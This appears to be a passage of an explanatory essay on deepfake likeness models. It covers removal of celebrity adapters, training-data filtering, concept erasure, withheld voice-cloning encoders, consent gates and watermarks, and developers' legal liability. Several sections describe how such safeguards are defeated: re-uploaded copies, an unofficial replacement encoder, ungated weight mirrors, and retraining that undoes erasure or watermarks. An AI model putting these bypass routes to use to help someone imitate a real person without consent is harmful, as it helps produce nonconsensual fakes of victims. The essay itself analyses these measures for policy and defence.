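The recall ended Microsoft's distribution of the larger model and the code for running it. People who wanted either had to trust someone else's copy, and a business worried about its legal position might decide not to. No one has published download figures from before and after the recall, so its effect on use is unknown. Microsoft also kept offering the smaller version, so the episode gives little idea of what a complete recall would do.

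### Does removal still reduce use?

Removing a popular model does not destroy it. Users copied files within a day of a rule change, re-uploaded thousands of them to a larger site, and could pay a few dollars for a replacement. Removal is still useful, because many people who would use an adapter they came across will not search for a hidden copy.

Before the ban, a visitor to Civitai could browse the "Celebrity" tag, look at preview pictures and download a file, possibly without having planned to imitate anyone. The copies on Hugging Face were not displayed this way, so someone now has to know that the adapter exists, search for it and trust an unlabelled file from a stranger. A classmate acting on impulse is more likely to give up than someone who has collected such models for years.

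In Wang and colleagues' study, the archive's entries averaged about 23,000 downloads, compared with about 1,500 for the models on Civitai. The archive's higher average seems to contradict the previous point, but it covers all the archive's models, most of which Civitai had not removed. A single pornographic model with 19 million downloads also adds nearly 2,300 to that average. The archive often links to files on other sites, so its download figures may not reflect how many people used the archive.

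Poor visibility has a drawback for victims. Four-fifths of the pages that stored the archived files had either no description or an empty one. Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report bad material, and users rarely report a page with no description of its contents. A removed adapter may therefore reach fewer people but stay online longer.

The effect on income is harder to judge, partly because uploaders earned little on Civitai itself. Hawkins and colleagues calculated that celebrity models had received about $1,500 in tips in total. Ghosh and colleagues found about $27,000 in rewards for bounties of every kind. Most people who uploaded celebrity adapters must have had other motives, such as attention or their own use of the models, so cutting off payments would not discourage them much.

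Some uploaders make money elsewhere and use model-sharing sites to advertise. Wang and colleagues describe one seller of adapters and pictures who had more than 3,000 recorded payments. They also found a group of 668 linked models whose makers advertised 914 completed commissions, mainly for pornography and fictional characters. A business like that needs a busy site to find customers, and would lose many of them if it had to move to obscure pages with names like "Test model".

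Prevention may work better than removal. Civitai said it had blocked about 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for making photorealistic images of minors. They took this as a sign that sites can keep out a category of model if they actively enforce their rules. However, few users would openly help restore such files, whereas hundreds joined the effort to save the celebrity models.

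Removing an adapter probably reduces casual use but does little to stop committed users. No study has measured how large the reduction is. The singer should still ask for removal as soon as possible, because she cannot get back copies that people have already downloaded.

### How to measure the effect

A useful study would follow particular models instead of counting whatever is online on a given day. Researchers would need a list of removed adapters, their monthly downloads before removal, and the downloads of every copy they could identify afterwards. They could then calculate how much of the demand had moved:

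share displaced = extra downloads of the copies ÷ downloads lost on the original site

Suppose the singer's adapter had 40 downloads a month on Civitai. If downloads of the copies rose by 36 a month after its removal, 90% of the demand would have moved and the removal would have achieved very little. If they rose by four, the removal would have prevented most of the downloads. Results near 90% across many adapters would support the view that removal merely shifts downloads to copies, and results near 10% would support the case for removal.

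Researchers would also need to track similar adapters that stayed online, because interest in any model fades as better ones appear. Civitai's ban doesn't allow this comparison, since it covered every real person at once. Tensor.Art's later restriction reportedly applied to celebrities. If private people's adapters stayed on that site, researchers could compare the two groups, though demand for celebrities' adapters is of a different kind. A site could produce better evidence by removing models in batches, in random order, over a few weeks.

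Only the hosting companies have complete download records, and nobody can count copies that people pass on privately. Any measure of a removal's effect would also have to count new adapters of the same person, or a removal that led someone to commission a replacement would look like a success.

The singer cares about how many fakes of her are made and shared, which downloads measure only indirectly. Researchers could count new fakes of people whose adapters had disappeared and compare that with the count for people whose adapters were still available. If downloads fell but the number of fakes did not, then most likely the heaviest users already had the files or had switched to tools that need only a photograph.

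## What can a developer do before release, and does the law require it?

A developer cannot take back weights that others have copied, as Microsoft found when it withdrew VibeVoice. Any safeguard therefore has to be in place on the day of release and keep working on computers the developer does not control. Developers have tried changing what a model learns, leaving out a component, restricting downloads and setting conditions on use, but American law requires almost none of this.

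### Filtering the training data

A developer can run a classifier, a program that scores pictures for nudity, over the training collection and discard every picture above a chosen score. The remaining pictures contain little nudity, so a model trained on them generates it badly.

Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, but had not done so effectively for the first version, released three months earlier. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) counted the sexual models that Civitai users had built on each version, and found 37,075 for version 1 and 186 for version 2. The company appears to have resumed training on sexual images for SDXL, released in July 2023, and users built 19,015 sexual models on that version.

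Those totals exaggerate the effect of filtering, because users built few models of any kind on version 2. The study's ratios imply about 76,000 non-sexual models for version 1 and about 930 for version 2. The number of sexual models per non-sexual model fell by about 60%. That is still a large drop, though changes in the model's design may explain part of it. Some users said they abandoned version 2 because it could not make sexual images, so filtering probably caused some of its unpopularity.

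A weak filter may achieve little. In one sentence of its report on the video model Wan 2.1, Alibaba says it filtered all the training data for sexual content, yet the model became popular for making sexual videos. Further training can also teach a filtered model what the developer left out.

Leaving named people out of the training data would help the singer less. The model could no longer produce a rough likeness from her name alone, but the hobbyist's thirty photographs would still supply her face. Filtering out nudity is more useful against a fake nude, because an adapter trained on clothed photographs relies on the general-purpose model for the rest of the picture, including the body.

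### Removing an identity from the weights

Developers can also edit a finished model so that it no longer responds to a name, a technique called concept erasure. One common version retrains the model towards a new target whenever the name appears in a prompt:

target = *N*(no prompt) − λ × [*N*(name) − *N*(no prompt)]

Here *N* is the original model's estimate of the noise in a picture, and λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the edit. The term in brackets measures how far the name pulls the picture towards the person, so subtracting it pushes the picture away from them.

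Erasing a person's likeness works fairly well on a model that nobody has retrained. *VisualErase* (2026) removed Taylor Swift's likeness, and attempts to recover it succeeded at most 8% of the time by an automatic count. The few pictures behind some of those successes did not look like her when inspected. *TEA* (2026) erased up to ten celebrities at once and tested the result against attackers with full access to the model. A method can score well on erasure just by producing pictures with nobody in them, but at least 96.8% of the pictures in this test still contained a face.

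Ordinary later training can weaken the edit. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased the concept of a gun from models and then trained them on something unrelated. With one established erasure method, a measure of how often guns reappeared rose from 2% to 24%. With the researchers' own method, which avoids editing the parts of the model that change least in later training, it rose from 0% to 6%. But they acknowledge that no existing method of this kind offers a general guarantee against someone who deliberately retrains a model on the erased concept, as the hobbyist does with the singer's photographs. They tested nudity, Van Gogh's style and guns, so the figures may differ for a person's face.

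The developer would also have to know whom to erase. Ten celebrities is a small number compared with the 2,083 models of identifiable people that Hawkins and colleagues found, and a private person would never be on the developer's list of people to erase.

### Withholding voice cloning

In March 2025 ByteDance released a speech model called MegaTTS 3. To clone a voice, the model needs an encoder, the component that converts a recording into numbers. ByteDance published the rest of the model but withheld the encoder "for security issues". Users could submit short clips, and ByteDance said it would publish the converted files after checking that the voices were "free from safety issues", but it did not say it would ask for the speakers' consent.

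In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, a user called twpc objected that withholding the encoder kept people from fully studying the model and finding its weaknesses. ByteDance's decision delayed voice cloning with this model but did not prevent it, because someone else later made an unofficial encoder that worked with the published files. The public demonstration page *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning* credits that person and lets visitors upload a recording and hear new speech in the same voice.

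In July 2025, the French laboratory Kyutai similarly withheld the cloning component of its speech model "to prevent abuse" and offered a library of several hundred voices instead (Kyutai, 2025). Its next model, Pocket TTS, released in January 2026, can run on the user's own computer and clone the voice in any recording, according to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech*. Kyutai let anyone download a version without cloning and put the cloning version behind an access gate.

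The gate can be bypassed because Kyutai released the weights under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone redistribute them with credit. OpenEnsemble's *pocket-tts* is an ungated copy of the English cloning weights. Its page repeats Kyutai's rule against cloning a voice without consent, but nobody has to accept the rule before downloading.

Withholding voice cloning from an open release can also be profitable. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* reports that Mistral left the encoder out of its open-weight speech model, Voxtral TTS, and offers custom voices only through its own platform. The company can both check and charge customers there.

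### Consent checks and watermarks

A program can refuse to clone a voice until the speaker agrees aloud. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) describes a "voice consent gate" that writes a new sentence for each session, including the name of the model and a statement of consent. The speaker reads the sentence aloud, and cloning begins only after speech-recognition software has checked the words. An existing recording, such as a singer's interview clip, would fail the check because it would not contain the new sentence. Hugging Face concedes that the gate is "not foolproof", since a synthetic voice might read the sentence.

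Such a gate suits a hosted service better than a download, because a user who has the code can remove the check. Even hosted services often lack one. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies had not taken basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The six included Lovo, which the two voice actors sued in New York. The developers of *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish speech system, keep their weights private and require a live reading for their highest-quality clones, but rely on the user's word for instant clones.

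A watermark is a hidden pattern that software can detect in a picture, recording or text. It could help a developer meet the EU AI Act's duty to mark output and help the singer prove that a picture is fake, but it would not show who made the picture. Users of downloaded weights could skip a separate marking step, so the developer has to train the mark into the weights.

Further training weakens marks of this kind. In tests of text models, *OpenMarkX* (2025) still detected 70% of marked output after 300 steps of later training, but only 37% after 1,500, with a false alarm rate of 5%. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026), which tested pictures, software read the hidden message with 65–70% accuracy after heavy retraining, where guessing would give 50%. Putting the mark in the decoder, the component that turns the model's numbers into a finished picture,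 avoided this loss, because training the rest of the model does not change the decoder.

### What developers of video models have done

Kamachee and colleagues also examined the makers of ten families of open-weight video models. They chose general-purpose models from 2024 or later that had more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. To see which ones people used for sexual material, they counted search results on six Reddit forums, on Civitai and on an archive of Civitai's models. They then divided each model's share of the sexual results by its share of the others. A ratio above 1 means the model appears more often in sexual contexts than expected from its general popularity.

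The researchers read each developer's technical report and licence for signs of safeguards. The table shows six of the ten families.

| Model | Ratio on Reddit | Ratio for models on Civitai and the archive | Reported filtering or testing for sexual content | Licence forbids non-consensual intimate imagery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | One sentence on filtering | No |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | None | Yes, in two sections |
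| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | None | Yes, briefly |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | None | No |
| Cosmos | 0.01 | 0.83 | Testing | Yes, briefly |
| Mochi 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | None | No |

None of the ten developers reported removing sexual capabilities from their models after training or releasing the models in stages. None reported testing what their models could do after users retrained them, though the researchers consider retrained versions a major source of misuse. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply.

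The study concludes that developers who release capable video models without effective filtering or other safeguards "foreseeably contribute" to harm they could have reduced. It also blames sites that host models designed to make fake intimate images. There is good evidence that misuse is concentrated in a few models, since Wan and Stable Video Diffusion together accounted for about 86% of the sexual results on Reddit.

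The evidence that developers' choices caused this pattern is weaker. Mochi 1's developer reported no safeguards, yet hardly anyone seems to have used the model for sexual material. Stable Video Diffusion had one of the most detailed licences but the largest share of sexual results on Reddit. Quality and ease of use may matter more than anything the developers reported. Wan made up 94% of the sexual videos the researchers counted on Civitai, but also 91% of the other videos. The earlier comparison of Stable Diffusion versions supports the study's argument better, because the same company changed its filtering between releases.

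The researchers counted sexual content in general, because searching for non-consensual images would have been unethical and possibly illegal. They had to assume that models popular for sexual content were also popular for non-consensual images. They also searched only English-language sites, and search results do not show how often people used a model. Closed release does not guarantee safety either. Weeks after the researchers finished collecting data, users of xAI's hosted Grok were making up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

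### Can the singer enforce a licence?

Developers often ban impersonation in the licence. The ban does not change what the software can do, so its value depends on whether someone can enforce it. The developer can sue a user who breaks the terms, but seldom knows who the users are and gains little by suing them. MegaTTS 3 has no such ban because ByteDance chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits any use.

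The singer is not a party to the licence. The voice actors could sue Lovo for breach of contract because they had exchanged the Fiverr messages themselves, but an outsider can sue on a contract only in limited circumstances. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court required that benefiting the outsider be "a motivating purpose" of the contracting parties, and that the outsider's lawsuit be consistent with the contract's objectives. The singer could argue that a ban on cloning people without their consent is meant to benefit those people. The developer would answer that the ban protects its own reputation, and many licences state that outsiders acquire no rights.

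A developer could settle the matter by stating in the licence that anyone imitated in breach of it may sue the user. The clause would be easy to add, but it would help the singer only against users who accepted the terms and whom she can find. Even without such a clause, a ban on impersonation could help her show that the stranger knew he needed her permission.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the singer would have to prove that the developer owed her a duty of reasonable care, failed to meet it, and so caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Everybody has a duty to take reasonable care to avoid harming people or property (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, 2025). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that AI developers may owe this duty to third parties as well as to customers.

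Courts hesitate to hold a defendant liable when a stranger's deliberate act directly causes the harm. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with illegal handguns argued that gun makers had marketed and distributed their products carelessly. New York's highest court held that the makers owed the victims no duty, partly because the connection between them was too remote and there were too many possible plaintiffs. A developer whose model can imitate almost anyone would cite this case to argue that it owes no duty to the people its users imitate.

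If there is a duty, a court may ask whether a precaution was worth its cost. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of taking it, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. Only the harm that the precaution would have prevented counts. Suppose filtering costs $200,000 and fake nudes made with the model would otherwise cause $1 million in harm. If filtering would prevent 40% of that harm, or $400,000, leaving it out was negligent. If users would retrain the model so quickly that filtering would prevent only 10%, or $100,000, leaving it out was reasonable. Tests of how long a safeguard lasts are therefore evidence of whether a developer was negligent in omitting it.

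The developer would also argue that it could not foresee the stranger's actions. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that no developer can predict which false statement a chatbot will invent, and that foreseeing harm in general does not settle how to divide the blame. The first point carries less weight for fake nudes. The developer need not have predicted the particular picture of the singer, since anyone releasing an image model today knows that some people will use it to make fake nudes of others.

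A developer may also argue in its defence that the user's own act broke the chain of causation. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a developer who blames a user for defeating its safeguards would have to prove who the user was and that he had defeated them, and possibly that they were sufficient. A developer of open weights will rarely know who the user was, and it can't prove that he defeated safeguards if there were none. Courts may also reject the defence when the misuse is exactly the danger that made the developer's conduct careless.

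The singer's greatest difficulty may be the type of harm she suffered. Negligence law mainly compensates bodily injury and property damage. The fee she would have charged for endorsing diet pills is a purely financial loss, which plaintiffs usually cannot recover in negligence. The law also strictly limits claims for emotional distress alone. Someone who became seriously ill after classmates shared a fake nude would have a better claim.

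### Product liability

American product liability law can make a business pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. Courts have traditionally applied it to physical goods and disagree about software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose son had died by suicide pursue product claims over a chatbot app's design, but not over the ideas it expressed. That app was a hosted service, not a set of released weights. In many states the singer would also have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and the limits on recovering for financial and emotional harm would still apply.

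Arkansas has gone further by statute. Kamachee and colleagues quote its Act 827, a 2025 law on intimate deepfakes, which lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of image-generation technology used to make such a deepfake if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards". This comes close to a duty of care at release, although the provision they quote gives the state, not the victim, the right to sue. It is uncertain whether a safeguard that users can remove by further training would count as reasonable.

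The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law on defective products. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (2026). Its recitals, reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, state that software is a product however it is supplied and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. They exclude information and "the mere source code of software" from the definition of a product. A developer might argue that bare weights are information too. A court could reply that weights function as a program, while source code must first be turned into one.

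The Directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, according to Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025). That should protect a student who publishes a model as a hobby. A company that gives away weights to attract paying customers is less likely to be protected. The IAPP (2024), a professional association for privacy specialists, says that supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial.

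The exception may discourage the licence terms discussed above. The Directive describes open-source software as software that people can freely use, modify and redistribute. A licence that forbids impersonation restricts use, so the ban could weaken a developer's claim to the exception. A sensible court would not penalise a developer for trying to prevent harm, but the wording leaves room to argue that the exception no longer applies.

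Even if the Directive applies, it would rarely help someone in the singer's position. It covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files. Under its recitals, financial loss or an invasion of privacy does not create liability by itself. A person with a diagnosed illness caused by a fake nude could qualify, but she would still have to prove that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her illness. The developer could not reduce its liability merely because someone else's act had contributed to the harm.

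### Should developers owe a duty of care?

The best argument for a duty is that the developer can act before any copies exist. Kamachee and colleagues argue that one company's precautions still help after a rival has released an unsafe model. They cite research on piracy in which removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined users could still find illegal copies. Small obstacles may matter more for fake nudes, since many of the people who make them are teenagers with little technical skill.

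The objection to a duty is that it would make developers liable for other people's wrongs and burden the smallest developers most. A large company can hire lawyers and buy insurance, but a university laboratory might stop publishing weights. Outside researchers would then be unable to examine how models work or test safeguards like those above. Kamachee and colleagues accept that some precautions, such as releasing a model in stages, are harder for academics and small developers.

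*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers who join an approved oversight scheme be protected from tort claims over users' misuse. A milder version would presume that these developers had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Liability under specific statutes would remain. Williams and colleagues suggest voluntary government guidance, which courts could consult when deciding what was reasonable.

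Lawmakers can limit a duty to spare small developers, so the burden on them is a poor reason to have no duty at all. Developers who train a large image or video model from scratch already spend heavily on data and computing, and filtering out sexual images adds comparatively little to that cost. A student who publishes a small change to somebody else's model has no such budget and no control over the original data. A duty could therefore apply to commercial developers of powerful models and require them to filter sexual images from the training data and test what the model does after ordinary retraining. The filtering would make consensual sexual art harder to produce, which is a real drawback for the artists.

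A duty to prevent every unauthorised likeness would be much harder to justify, because no developer knows how to do that. Filtering out nudity or erasing the singer's name would not have stopped the diet-pill advertisement, so the singer could not show that the developer caused it by failing to take either precaution.
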